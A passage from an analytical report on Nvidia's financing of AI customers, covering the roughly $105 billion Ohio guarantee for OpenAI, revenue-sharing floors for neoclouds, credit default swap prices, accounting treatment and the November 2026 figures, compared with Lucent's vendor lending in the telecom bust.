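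Hong links the reduction to investors' worries about circular financing, but Nvidia may have postponed part of the risk rather than avoided it. The signed guarantee is about $25 billion per gigawatt, so guaranteeing all eight gigawatts on the same terms would require almost $200 billion. If the July figure covered the whole campus, which the reports don't establish, nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from making the second half of the campus optional.

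An option is still much safer for Nvidia than a commitment, because Nvidia can see whether OpenAI pays its rent and whether rival tenants want the site before deciding whether to support more of it.

### The price of insuring Nvidia's debt

Investors who hold a company's bonds can insure them with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so at 40 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $40,000 a year.

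Bill Birmingham, a managing director at the investment firm Rex Financial, said the price of five-year insurance on Nvidia's debt rose from 40 to 82 basis points when reports of the $250 billion figure appeared in July. He said the smaller final figure didn't reassure investors because they read it as "less demand and not less risk" (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

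A common rule of thumb estimates the yearly chance of default by dividing the yearly fee by the share of the debt that a bondholder would lose in a default, usually assumed to be 60%. By this rule, 40 basis points implies about a 3% chance of default within five years, and 82 implies about 7%. These are probably overestimates, because sellers also charge for taking the risk. So investors had become more worried about Nvidia but still thought it unlikely to default.

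Market data confirm both of Birmingham's numbers but not the timing. 财联社's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, cites price data from the exchange operator ICE. The price rose by about 14 basis points on 27 July, to a high of about 82. That was the largest intraday rise since active trading in these contracts began in November 2025, but only a third of the increase from 40.

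By 27 July, Nvidia was also reportedly negotiating AI infrastructure deals worth more than $750 billion in total, including possible financing for a $350 billion project to supply OpenAI with chips. It had also sold $25 billion of bonds in June, which almost quadrupled its debt. Even a company with no guarantees would probably have had to pay more to borrow after such an increase in debt.

Insuring other technology companies' debt became more expensive at the same time, according to prices in MarketWatch's *Why Nvidia's stock is dodging the AI credit scare* (2026).

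| Company | 2 June 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 40 | 84 |
| Broadcom | 41 | About 132 |
| Oracle | About 151 | 252 |

Nvidia's price rose less than half as much, in basis points, as either of the others. Much of its increase therefore reflects general worries about AI spending, and the Ohio guarantee explains at most part of it. Those worries are also a simpler explanation than Birmingham's for why Nvidia's price was still above 80 in October.

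Ratings matter because SB Energy's lenders will rely on Nvidia's credit for up to 20 years. In July Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, warned that opaque, off-balance-sheet AI deals could lead to downgrades. On 25 November the rating firm S&P put Nvidia's AA rating on watch for a downgrade. trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026) reports that S&P was concerned not about such deals but about how Nvidia was governed after Huang resigned as chief executive and returned within two weeks. Morales (2026), in *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*, quotes S&P's concern that board members "may have compromised their independence". Unless investigations or new revelations damaged the business, S&P expected to lower the rating by only one step, which would still leave Nvidia a much stronger borrower than OpenAI.

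### Nvidia's money in the AI laboratories

Nvidia had invested cash in AI labs before it guaranteed their rent. Kress's total of nearly $50 billion invested in the leading labs includes money for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, but she did not break it down by company. She called it a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period, which must mean several years. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia had free cash flow of $70 billion and added a net $31 billion to its holdings in private companies of all kinds.

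The total also shows that Nvidia's $100 billion deal with OpenAI, still unsigned in December 2025, had not gone ahead in full by August 2026. In July 2026 Nvidia had another $25 billion of commitments to buy shares in AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. Even if OpenAI had received all of the $50 billion and was due all of the $25 billion, the sum would be well short of $100 billion.

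The Ohio guarantee is about as large as the investment Nvidia planned in 2025, but Nvidia keeps its cash unless the customer defaults. However, it gets no OpenAI shares for taking this risk.

On the August call, Kress said Nvidia would also provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly two gigawatts of computing for a second lab, which she did not name, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). At Ohio's $25 billion per gigawatt, the support would add almost $50 billion, although Nvidia may be backing a smaller share of the cost. Nvidia's August list of guarantees did not include this support.

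Kress expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028 to come from labs that need its financial backing. Gerut puts the revenue forecast for that year at $690 billion to $700 billion, so the labs' share would be roughly $175 billion. Kress said the rest of the computing would go to investment-grade customers or customers backed by an investment-grade company. Nvidia is an investment-grade company, so if its own backing counts, the second group could include neoclouds in the revenue-sharing program.

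### "We see it differently"

Kress raised the main criticism herself, telling analysts she knew some people would call this support circular financing. She replied that the labs have proven technology and rapidly growing use, and that a shortage of computing limits their growth. She expected excellent returns from the investments and from the business they create. She also said Nvidia's risk was limited because its equipment is "fungible and durable" and can go to other customers.

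Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post about the Ohio deal, answers the question of whether the deal is circular with, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." This is a good answer if OpenAI can cover the lease with revenue from its customers. But according to Hong, Nvidia told investors that each gigawatt would require $50 billion to $60 billion of total spending, and that OpenAI would have to reinvest future revenue to fund its construction. At that rate, the first 4.25 gigawatts would require $213 billion to $255 billion. If revenue grows more slowly than planned, OpenAI will need more money from investors, and Nvidia has been one of the largest investors in AI labs.

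The argument about moving equipment has a bigger problem, because the Ohio guarantee covers land, power and buildings. If OpenAI defaults and its GPUs go to a cloud company in Texas, whoever financed the GPUs gets some money back, but the Ohio building is left empty and Nvidia may owe the full guaranteed amount. Nvidia's loss shrinks only if a new tenant moves into the Ohio site.

Nvidia says in its post that it could find another qualified tenant for the site among cloud companies, enterprises, labs and start-ups. There are good reasons to think it could, at least in normal times. The nine phases average about 470 megawatts each, so no single tenant would have to take the whole site. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* argues that lenders can assess land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, and that the difficult part is the risk of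 the tenant failing. Sites with this much power are scarce, and Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. The new gas-fired power plants for the campus will also be connected to the grid, so some of the electricity could go to other users.

How much this helps depends on why OpenAI fails. Suppose it defaults at the end of 2030, when the guarantee would be $101 billion under the rough schedule above. If OpenAI has lost customers to other labs, those labs will need computing, and new leases might recover 80% of the guaranteed value, leaving Nvidia to pay about $20 billion. If demand for AI computing has collapsed, new leases might recover only 30%, and Nvidia would pay about $71 billion.

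Universal Asset Owners also points out that Nvidia's revenue depends partly on the tenant it is guaranteeing, and that the site's value depends on demand for Nvidia's products. Nvidia could afford a $71 billion payment today, since that is about equal to its free cash flow in the first half of fiscal 2027. But in a collapse, its cash flow would be much lower, and other customers might be drawing on its guarantees too.

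### Compared with revenue sharing

| | Revenue sharing | Ohio guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What Nvidia guarantees | A minimum income from computing, typically for six years | Part of the lease and power payments, for up to 20 years |
| When Nvidia pays | Customers rent too little of the capacity | OpenAI defaults and a new tenant or buyer pays too little |
| Size | $36 billion across several cloud companies in July 2026 | Up to $105 billion for one tenant |
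| What Nvidia gets besides equipment sales | A share of revenue above the floor | Near-exclusive use of the site for its equipment |

A mild downturn would cost Nvidia money first through revenue sharing, because it has to pay for unrented computing even if every cloud company is still solvent. In Ohio it would pay nothing as long as OpenAI could cover the rent. The Ohio guarantee is less likely to cost Nvidia money in any given year, but a single default could cost far more than the failure of a company like Sharon AI. Nvidia would also get no computing for that money, unlike under a revenue floor, because it would be covering the shortfall left after someone else had taken the site.

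The Ohio deal accounted for 97% of the $108.5 billion of guarantees that Nvidia reported in August. Nvidia is also relying on OpenAI for future sales, and puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. The neocloud deals don't fully diversify this risk, because OpenAI also rents from neoclouds, including Firmus. If OpenAI failed, some neoclouds would lose a large customer when Nvidia lost a tenant in Ohio.

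Nvidia has disclosed no fee for the Ohio guarantee and no share of the rent. Its main reward is exclusivity, which is valuable only to the extent that OpenAI would otherwise have filled the buildings with competing chips. If a bank charged 1% a year for the same guarantee, and the exposure fell evenly over each 20-year lease, the fees would total about $10.5 billion. Nvidia would earn at least that much gross profit if exclusivity won it a tenth of one generation's sales. For a tenant as risky as OpenAI, a bank might charge 4%, or $42 billion, and Nvidia would need to win about 30–40% of a generation's sales. It might also earn the money over several generations. The first buildings open in 2028, after the period in which Kress was confident that supply would limit Nvidia's sales. Chips sold to the campus are therefore more likely to be extra sales than those Nvidia sends to neoclouds today.

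## How much Nvidia has promised, and the conditions stated in November 2026

By late August 2026 Nvidia had promised up to $164.5 billion to help other companies get data centres and computing, and the Ohio guarantee is the largest item. The total is more than a year's free cash flow, about $140 billion at the pace of the first half of fiscal 2027. The circumstances in which these promises would cost Nvidia money vary widely, and none of the promises had cost it any cash by that date.

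### What the $164.5 billion contains

All four parts appear in Nvidia's August commentary on its results.

| Promise | Amount | Share of total | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantee | $105 billion | 64% | OpenAI defaults and a new tenant or buyer pays too little |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | 22% | Customers rent too little of a cloud company's capacity |
| Leases meant for third parties | $20 billion | 12% | From the start of each lease, unless another company takes it over |
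| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | 2% | A cloud company defaults on its lease |

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds the same $164.5 billion total to more than $7 billion that Nvidia has invested, or agreed to invest, directly in AI cloud companies, as Parekh explains. That headline and Dina's are misleading because they treat the whole sum as a bet on neoclouds. Nearly two-thirds of the $164.5 billion is for one site in Ohio, where OpenAI will rent from a power and data-centre developer. Without that site, Nvidia's promises come to $59.5 billion.

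That smaller figure isn't a complete measure of Nvidia's support for neoclouds either, because Nvidia separately listed another $29 billion of contracts to buy cloud services, mainly for its own research. These probably include its rentals from Lambda and IREN. Such contracts help a neocloud borrow in much the same way as a revenue floor does, even if Nvidia would have needed the computing anyway.

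Other totals are larger because they include different things. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, gets to $581 billion by counting Nvidia's orders with its own suppliers and $101 billion of shares in start-ups and neoclouds. Nvidia owes the suppliers for parts it has ordered, and it already owns the shares, so most of that total is not support for customers.

Only the $20 billion of leases is a fixed obligation. Nvidia signed these leases itself, for about 15 years each, and expects to transfer them to other companies. If it can't find any, it owes the rent even if no customer defaults. A landlord might also require Nvidia to stay liable after a transfer, which would turn the lease into another guarantee.

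### When the payments would fall due

Nvidia's schedule spreads the AI cloud agreements over at least five years. The first payments fall in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028.

| Fiscal year | AI cloud agreements | Leases meant for third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $0 | $0 |
| 2028 | $6 billion | $0 |
| 2029 | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $7 billion | $1 billion |
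| 2031 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| 2032 and later | $9 billion | $17 billion |
| Total | $36 billion | $20 billion |

These amounts are the most Nvidia would pay under the agreements. It would spend $8 billion in fiscal 2029 only if all the supported sites were running and outside customers rented none of the supported capacity. That would equal about three weeks of Nvidia's free cash flow at its early 2026 rate.

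Sharon AI's floor of $4.9 billion is about one-seventh of the AI cloud total. If the other agreements are of similar size, Nvidia has only six or seven more, so the failure of one or two partners would make a noticeable difference.

### When a chip sale becomes revenue

Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, a seller records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, which for chips is usually around delivery. The seller can record the sale before the customer has found anyone to rent the chips, as long as the customer is likely to pay. A bank loan meets that condition, even if the bank lent only because of Nvidia's promise.

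Nvidia receives its share of the rent later. If accountants treat that share as part of the price of the chips, it is "variable consideration" under ASC 606. Nvidia then has to estimate the amount at the time of the sale, but can include only as much as it is unlikely to have to reverse. GPU rents are hard to predict six years ahead, so Nvidia will probably record most of its share as the cloud companies earn it. The August commentary also separates revenue from the "upfront sale" and the later revenue share.

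The promise to buy computing is harder to account for, because Nvidia may end up paying a company that has just paid it. ASC 606 asks whether the seller is buying something or giving back part of the price. Suppose Nvidia sells chips for $100 and later pays the customer $10 for computing:

- If the computing is worth $10, Nvidia reports $100 of revenue and a separate expense of $10.
- If it is worth only $6, the other $4 is effectively a discount, and revenue is $96.
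- If nobody can reasonably estimate what it is worth, the whole $10 comes off, and revenue is $90.

Nvidia's profit is the same in all three cases, but its reported sales and growth differ. In the July example, Nvidia guaranteed $3 an hour for each of 16,000 GPUs, and the chip order for the whole site was worth $1.8 billion. If each GPU-hour were worth only $2.50, Nvidia could overpay by up to $420 million over six years. If Nvidia expected to pay for a quarter of the hours, it would deduct about $105 million from revenue, or 6% of the sale.

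At mid-2026 prices, there would probably be little to deduct. Nishball and colleagues estimate $4.00 an hour for a six-year contract, well above both the $3 in this example and Sharon AI's floor. But few rental prices are public, so an auditor would have to decide how much to trust such estimates.

Nvidia's promises mostly stay off its balance sheet. A company records a purchase of computing when it receives the computing, so the $36 billion appears only in Nvidia's list of commitments. A guarantee creates a liability from the start, but the amount recorded is the estimated value of the protection, not the maximum payment. For a $3.5 billion guarantee that will probably never be used, that amount could be a small fraction of the maximum.

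### Stronger customers are paying later

Nvidia also gives customers ordinary credit by waiting for payment. Its average collection time rose from 45 days in the quarter to April 2026 to 60 days in the quarter to July, when customers owed it $63.1 billion. At that quarter's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of interest-free credit. Cash flow from operations fell by $26 billion from the previous quarter. Nvidia attributed the drop to taxes and higher working capital (money tied up in items such as customers' unpaid bills and inventory).

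Tunguz considers this a way of financing non-hyperscaler buyers, whose purchases were growing faster. But Nvidia says it extended payment terms to "certain investment-grade customers" on large agreements lasting several quarters. Few neoclouds are investment-grade, and even CoreWeave was paying about 10% on its unsecured bonds.

Neoclouds could still benefit indirectly. They mostly buy Nvidia's chips through server makers and distributors, some of which are investment-grade companies. If Nvidia gives a server maker an extra month to pay, the server maker can give its own customers more time too. Nvidia's figures don't show how often this happens.

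The rise from 45 to 60 days also looks more unusual than it is, because the April figure was low. Collection took 54 days in the quarter to July 2025 and 53 in the next one, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*. Customers were taking only six days longer than a year earlier, a difference worth about $6 billion.

### The November figures

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending 25 October. Its guarantees had reached $118 billion, up $9.5 billion in three months, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had still not paid anything under them.

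The Ohio guarantee was still $105 billion, so the entire increase came from other guarantees, which rose from $3.5 billion to $13 billion. In the same three months, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of its revenue-sharing deals. That may have been a sign of caution, but Nvidia's guarantees still grew.

The commitments to neoclouds seem to have fallen, but this is less certain because the available figures may not cover the same things. Kress put the commitments at $32 billion, according to DoNews, compared with $36 billion of AI cloud agreements in July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a main total of $390 billion and an overall total of $540 billion for Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers. The $150 billion difference equals the $118 billion of guarantees plus the $32 billion of neocloud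 commitments.

That leaves nothing for a separate line of third-party leases, which Nvidia had listed next to the AI cloud agreements in July. Nvidia either moved the leases into the main total, passed them on to other companies, or included whatever remains of them in the $32 billion. In the last case, the right comparison is with July's combined $56 billion, and the commitments fell by $24 billion rather than $4 billion.

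Nvidia most likely moved the leases. Adding them to July's main total of $366 billion gives $386 billion, close to the $390 billion in October. Nvidia also had $102 billion of lease and cloud commitments in October. The four lines of this kind added up to $110 billion in July, so if the definition is the same, the total fell by only $8 billion. The $36 billion and $32 billion are therefore probably comparable, but these sums can't prove it.

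The figure may have fallen because some cloud companies found customers, which reduces what Nvidia might owe, or because Nvidia dropped deals it had paused. Only the first would be good news about demand. Nvidia didn't reduce the figure by making payments, since none were due before fiscal 2028. Sharon AI's agreement accounts for almost none of the change, since it was still worth $4.88 billion in November.

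### Financing first, then working machines

Kress also said on 17 November that Nvidia owes nothing under these promises until the neocloud has secured its financing, deployed the capacity, got it working and had it accepted.

The reports differ on which promises she meant. DoNews applies the financing condition to the $32 billion for neoclouds. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) describes similar conditions for the Ohio campus, where the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are all under way. Nvidia probably has comparable conditions for both, since it would have little reason to pay for an unfinished building.

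Under the financing condition, Nvidia's promise takes effect only if the neocloud gets a loan, but the neocloud needs the promise to get the loan. A lender can resolve this by signing a loan that depends on Nvidia's commitment, so that both agreements take effect together. The condition still protects Nvidia, because the promise never takes effect if no lender will finance the project even with Nvidia's support.

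The requirement for working machines matters more to the lender. Nvidia normally records its sale around delivery, when the machines may still need months of installation and testing. If the site's power connection is late, Nvidia already has the lender's money, but its promise to pay for computing hasn't started. The lender and the neocloud's shareholders carry the risk of that delay. For the invented company with a $1.1 billion loan at 7%, a one-year delay would add $77 million of interest with no guaranteed income to pay it.

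Kress described this as a clarification of existing terms. Technopolis News's report that Nvidia had not made the terms public before is only partly right, because Nvidia said in August that the Ohio guarantees would take effect in phases, subject to conditions that include data centres becoming ready for service. For neoclouds, the need for working machines normally follows from the take-or-pay terms, but the financing condition seems to have been new to the public. It could have been in the contracts all along, but outsiders can't check because the contracts are private.

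She told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which types of companies it would help with financing. This promise to be selective wasn't entirely new either, since Nvidia had written in August that it would help "select customers" and focus on exceptional sites with "visible, durable demand". The November statement changed the emphasis, and perhaps how strictly Nvidia would apply its own test.

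The conditions also make the reported totals harder to interpret. The $32 billion presumably includes promises to companies that have yet to get a loan or install a machine. Some of these promises may never take effect, so the total overstates what Nvidia could owe on sites ready today. It is also a poor guide to what Nvidia could owe in 2029, when most of the sites should be open.

### How much of Nvidia's business comes from neoclouds

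Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to neoclouds. The closest figure is for ACIE, its category for data-centre customers other than hyperscalers. ACIE made up 41.2% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2025, 45.3% in the quarter to July 2026 and 44.1% in the quarter to October 2026.

ACIE covers much more than neoclouds. It includes industrial companies and other enterprises, and Kress's description also covers governments and "air-gap" data centres, which have no outside network connection (Fortune, 2026). A bank that buys GPUs for its own building, for example, counts towards ACIE but needs no revenue floor and doesn't compete for the neoclouds' customers.

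ACIE may also leave out a company that some readers would call a neocloud. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved an unnamed customer from ACIE to the hyperscale group because the customer's business model had changed. Nvidia adjusted the earlier figures to match, so the move doesn't distort the trend.

By a rough calculation, neoclouds would account for about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027, which covers nearly the same period as calendar 2026. Kress's estimates imply that they were buying about $125 billion of Nvidia equipment in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the fiscal year should be about $390 billion if the company meets its forecast for the final quarter. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts that forecast at almost $130 billion for the whole company. The share is approximate partly because installation dates and sales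 dates don't match exactly.

Only some of those sales depend on Nvidia's support. CoreWeave, for example, has contracts with Meta that lenders accept without Nvidia's backing. If all $36 billion of AI cloud agreements resembled Sharon AI's, whose floor is 2.7 times the price of the equipment, they would support about $13 billion of sales, around a tenth of what neoclouds were buying in a single year.

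### If half of the cloud agreements were called

If GPU rents fell sharply in 2028 and Nvidia had to pay half of what it promised for fiscal 2029, it would pay $4 billion, or 3% of its annual free cash flow at the pace of early 2026. Paying half over the whole life of the agreements would cost $18 billion.

The bill could rise quickly from nothing to far more than half. The cloud company is free to rent to others (SemiAnalysis, 2026), and will do so while market rents are above the guaranteed rate. If rents fall below that rate, and the contract lets the company offer unsold hours to Nvidia at the guaranteed rate, it will earn more by doing that. For Sharon AI, rents would have to drop by about 44%, from the $4.16 an hour in its August contract, to reach the floor of $2.33. Below that, every cloud company with a similar floor would have the same incentive.

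If cloud companies used all their guarantees in fiscal 2029, Nvidia would owe $8 billion. It could cover that by buying back fewer shares, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone.

Lost chip sales would be much more serious. When rents are low, neoclouds have little reason to buy more GPUs, and lenders have even less reason to finance them. At the pace of the July quarter, ACIE customers spend about $161 billion a year with Nvidia. If they spent half as much, Nvidia would lose about $60 billion a year in gross profit at a 75% margin.

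| Invented stress case, fiscal 2029 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia pays half of the year's AI cloud agreements | $4 billion |
| Nvidia pays all of them | $8 billion |
| Rent on leases that no other company takes over | $1 billion |
| Gross profit lost if ACIE customers buy half as much | $60 billion |
| For comparison: a year's free cash flow at the pace of early 2026 | $140 billion |

A 3.3% fall in ACIE sales would cost Nvidia as much gross profit as the $4 billion of payments. So for an investor worried about falling rents, Nvidia's sales forecast matters far more than its promises to neoclouds.

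Hyperscalers might buy some of the chips that neoclouds no longer wanted, which would help if neoclouds couldn't borrow enough. It would help much less if an oversupply of computing were pushing down GPU rental prices, because hyperscalers rent out GPUs too and would face the same low prices.

Nvidia also had $279 billion of commitments to suppliers for parts in July, including $88 billion due in fiscal 2029, which is eleven times the AI cloud payments for that year. It made these commitments to meet the demand it expects from all its customers. They aren't vendor financing, but if demand fell, they would be a bigger problem than the revenue floors. Nvidia might sell the parts later, cancel some orders at a cost or write off what it couldn't use.

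The stress case leaves out the Ohio guarantee. Under the earlier assumptions, a default there in a weak market could cost Nvidia around $71 billion. It is the only listed promise that could cost as much as the lost chip sales.

The Information compares Nvidia to a central bank for the companies that buy its chips. The comparison works well in normal times, when Nvidia's promise makes other lenders willing to lend, but badly in a crisis. A central bank can create money when borrowers are failing, while Nvidia would have to pay out of its profits, which would be falling for the same reason.

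### Who gains if Nvidia is more selective

Much of the response to the November results was about whether Nvidia could manage without Huang. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) thought the company had made a convincing case that it could, at least in the short term. He noted that it had raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to roughly 75%. Nvidia is unlikely to have raised the forecast if it expected stricter financing to reduce its total sales.

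Technopolis News focused more on the financing and concluded that the change could tighten credit for neoclouds and AI labs. Credit was already tight. Parekh reports that in one week of October, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20%, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. In the SemiAnalysis model, a neocloud that borrows at 10% already has a thin margin, so one that had to pay 15% on all its debt would probably lose money.

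Nvidia's shareholders may prefer a stricter policy. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that the company's support for its customers had hurt its share price. If so, giving up a few weak projects might gain Nvidia more in market value than it would lose in sales, especially while other buyers are waiting for the chips.

Those other buyers are mainly hyperscalers, so tighter support could strengthen the companies that Nvidia wants to depend on less. Hyperscalers can pay for GPUs without help and rent them to the same start-ups that a neocloud would have served. Kress said on Nvidia's August call that Amazon's cloud business alone plans to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. That is 50 times as many as at Sharon AI's site in Melbourne. Nvidia would sell as many chips this year, but more would go to customers that are designing their own chips.

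ACIE's share fell from 45.3% to 44.1%, which fits this argument but is weak evidence for it. The quarter ended more than three weeks before Kress spoke, and ACIE sales still grew by about 18%. Hyperscaler purchases grew faster, partly because hyperscalers were the first to use Vera Rubin systems.

Larger neoclouds might gain as well. CoreWeave can show lenders several years of repayments and contracts with well-known customers, while a company like Sharon AI has only begun to build such a record. If Nvidia supports fewer newcomers, established neoclouds will face less competition for chips, sites and customers. Much of the business might then stay with neoclouds instead of moving to hyperscalers.

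Nvidia has also partnered with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, Fortune reports. That is more than 15 times the $32 billion Nvidia has committed to neoclouds. If these investors lend based on a neocloud's own customers, Nvidia can be selective about which neoclouds it backs without cutting off credit to the smaller ones, but if they require Nvidia's guarantee first, its commitments will keep growing.

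## Lucent and the telecom suppliers that financed their customers

Critics of Nvidia's financing most often compare it to lending by telecom equipment makers in the late 1990s. New telephone and internet carriers wanted to build networks but had little money. Lucent, Nortel, Cisco and others gave them loans, which the carriers spent on the lenders' equipment. Many of these carriers went bankrupt in 2000 and 2001. Lucent was the most aggressive lender, according to Tech Monitor.

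### Why Lucent lent, and how much

Lucent Technologies was AT&T's equipment business until AT&T spun it off in 1996. Its largest customers were established phone companies that could buy equipment without supplier financing, but the start-ups competing with them often couldn't. Lucent wrote in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001), that some customers would consider only suppliers that arranged or provided long-term financing.

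According to Treasury & Risk (2002), finance executive Martina Hund-Mejean found that Lucent's sales team had ignored warnings about customers' credit and offered enough financing to close each deal, because investors were pressing Lucent for double-digit growth.

Some of the terms were unusually generous. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* quotes a 2010 CNN profile of Pathnet, a small carrier with barely $100 million of equity and $350 million of junk bonds. Lucent agreed to lend it another $440 million, more than the full price of the equipment it was buying. A neocloud, by contrast, usually has to raise 20–30% of the price of its chips from shareholders.

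| Lucent, year to 30 September | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.9 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Loans and guarantees promised to customers, at year end | $8.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Part of these that customers had drawn | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Provisions for unpaid bills and customer financing | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Cash used in operations | $0.7 billion | $3.4 billion |

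In fiscal 2002 revenue fell to $12.3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002), partly because Lucent had sold some of its businesses. It set aside another $1.3 billion for bad debts and customer financing that year. (Some accounts, including Tunguz's, give peak revenue of about $38 billion. Lucent later restated its figures to leave out businesses it was selling or spinning off.)

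The total financing that Lucent had promised customers fell by a third in fiscal 2001, but the amount they had drawn rose by half, just as many of them were running out of money.

### Winstar, from credit line to bankruptcy

Winstar was a start-up that provided broadband through small dish antennas. In October 1998 Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line to build its network, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Lucent would supply the equipment, or finance purchases from other companies where it had no suitable product.

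Lucent was also a customer of Winstar, one of the telecom companies it supplied and financed. Winstar's chief executive, Will Rouhana, told Wired in 1999 that Lucent had guaranteed Winstar $100 million of business. Nvidia likewise became CoreWeave's supplier, customer and financier, although it bought shares instead of making loans.

Microsoft and several investment firms also invested $900 million in Winstar in December 1999, and the company raised another $1 billion in November 2000, Zitron reports. This outside investment didn't show that the business would work, and the same caution applies when Nvidia points to independent investors in its customers' projects.

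Lucent and Winstar signed a new loan contract in May 2000 (Lucent Technologies, *Credit Agreement*, 2000). By the following spring, Lucent had to choose between lending more money, which it might also lose, and stopping, in which case Winstar would probably fail without repaying the earlier loans.

Lucent stopped financing Winstar, which said that Lucent had failed to make a $90 million payment due on 31 March 2001 (CNNfn, *Winstar files bankruptcy*, 2001). In mid-April Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments (Gregson, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*, 2001). On 18 April it filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, arguing that Lucent's missed payment had caused its failure.

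IDT, another telecom company, bought Winstar's assets later that year. In December 2005 a bankruptcy judge ordered Lucent to pay Winstar's trustees $244 million plus interest, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Loses First Round of Bankruptcy Suit*. Lucent had used its power as lender to coerce Winstar into buying products it didn't need, according to ABI's summary of the ruling, *Shubert v. Lucent Techs. Inc. (In re Winstar Communs. Inc.)*. The judge also moved Lucent's claim behind those of other creditors.

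This was a very clear case of false demand, since the buyer had no use for the goods. Nobody has shown that Nvidia did anything similar. It has little reason to force its chips on anyone while other customers are waiting for them.

### How the losses added up

Lucent's gross margin was 40.5% in fiscal 2000, so equipment it sold for $100 cost about $60 to make. If Lucent lent a carrier the full price and got nothing back, it lost that $60. Nvidia would lose $25 on the same sale because its gross margin is 75%. Lucent therefore lost money on fully financed sales once more than about 40% of the loans went entirely unpaid, compared with 75% for Nvidia.

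The resale value of the equipment covered little of such losses. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. Two months later, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, or 14 cents for each dollar of credit. A carrier that could buy nearly new equipment at such prices had less reason to order from Nortel or Lucent, so a supplier could lose the loan and then lose a new sale to its own used equipment. It is unclear how many sales the suppliers lost this way.

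Sometimes the lender ended up with the equipment. Lucent had almost finished building a mobile network for One.Tel, an Australian carrier, when One.Tel failed in May 2001. Lucent kept the network, but the company that was supposed to run it was being liquidated.

Lucent had hoped to avoid much of this risk by selling its loans to banks and other investors, but few wanted them when it most needed to sell. In April 2001, Lucent and TeleCorp, a wireless carrier, could not sell $425 million of such debt, according to GlobalCapital's *No Rally In Sight For Downtrodden Telecom Sector*. The rating firms also cut Lucent's own debt to junk, which raised its borrowing costs.

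Lucent's US revenue fell by $6.1 billion in fiscal 2001. The company attributed about half of the decline to lower spending by its largest customers and most of the rest to the start-up carriers. It also acknowledged that it had lost revenue by becoming more selective about which customers it financed.

### What Chanos and Burry argued

Jim Chanos, a short seller known for his warnings about Enron, has made the comparison repeatedly. In June 2025 he likened the dominant AI companies to Cisco and Lucent and warned that a pullback might be close, according to Fortune (2025). That December he argued that the GPU buyers CoreWeave and Oracle overstated their future profits by overestimating how long GPUs would last, Benzinga's *Nvidia's Depreciation Time Bomb* (2025) reported. In June 2026 he compared AI spending to the telecom build-out of 1999–2000 and described several vulnerable companies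 as being in "equipment leasing", according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, prefers Cisco as the precedent for Nvidia. *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025) covered the November 2025 essay in which he first developed the comparison. Cisco sold the key hardware for a boom that rested on exaggerated forecasts of internet traffic. It lent to some carriers, but the comparison doesn't depend on that, so Burry could be right about Nvidia even if its guarantees never cost it anything.

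Burry later put more weight on the financing. In May 2026, he accepted in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026) that demand was strong but argued that a temporary phase of training and benchmarking was distorting it. In July he argued that much of the demand came from off-balance-sheet financing rather than end customers. In August he called the problem far more dangerous to the economy than Enron, as 董静 (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time, so he stood to gain if investors agreed.

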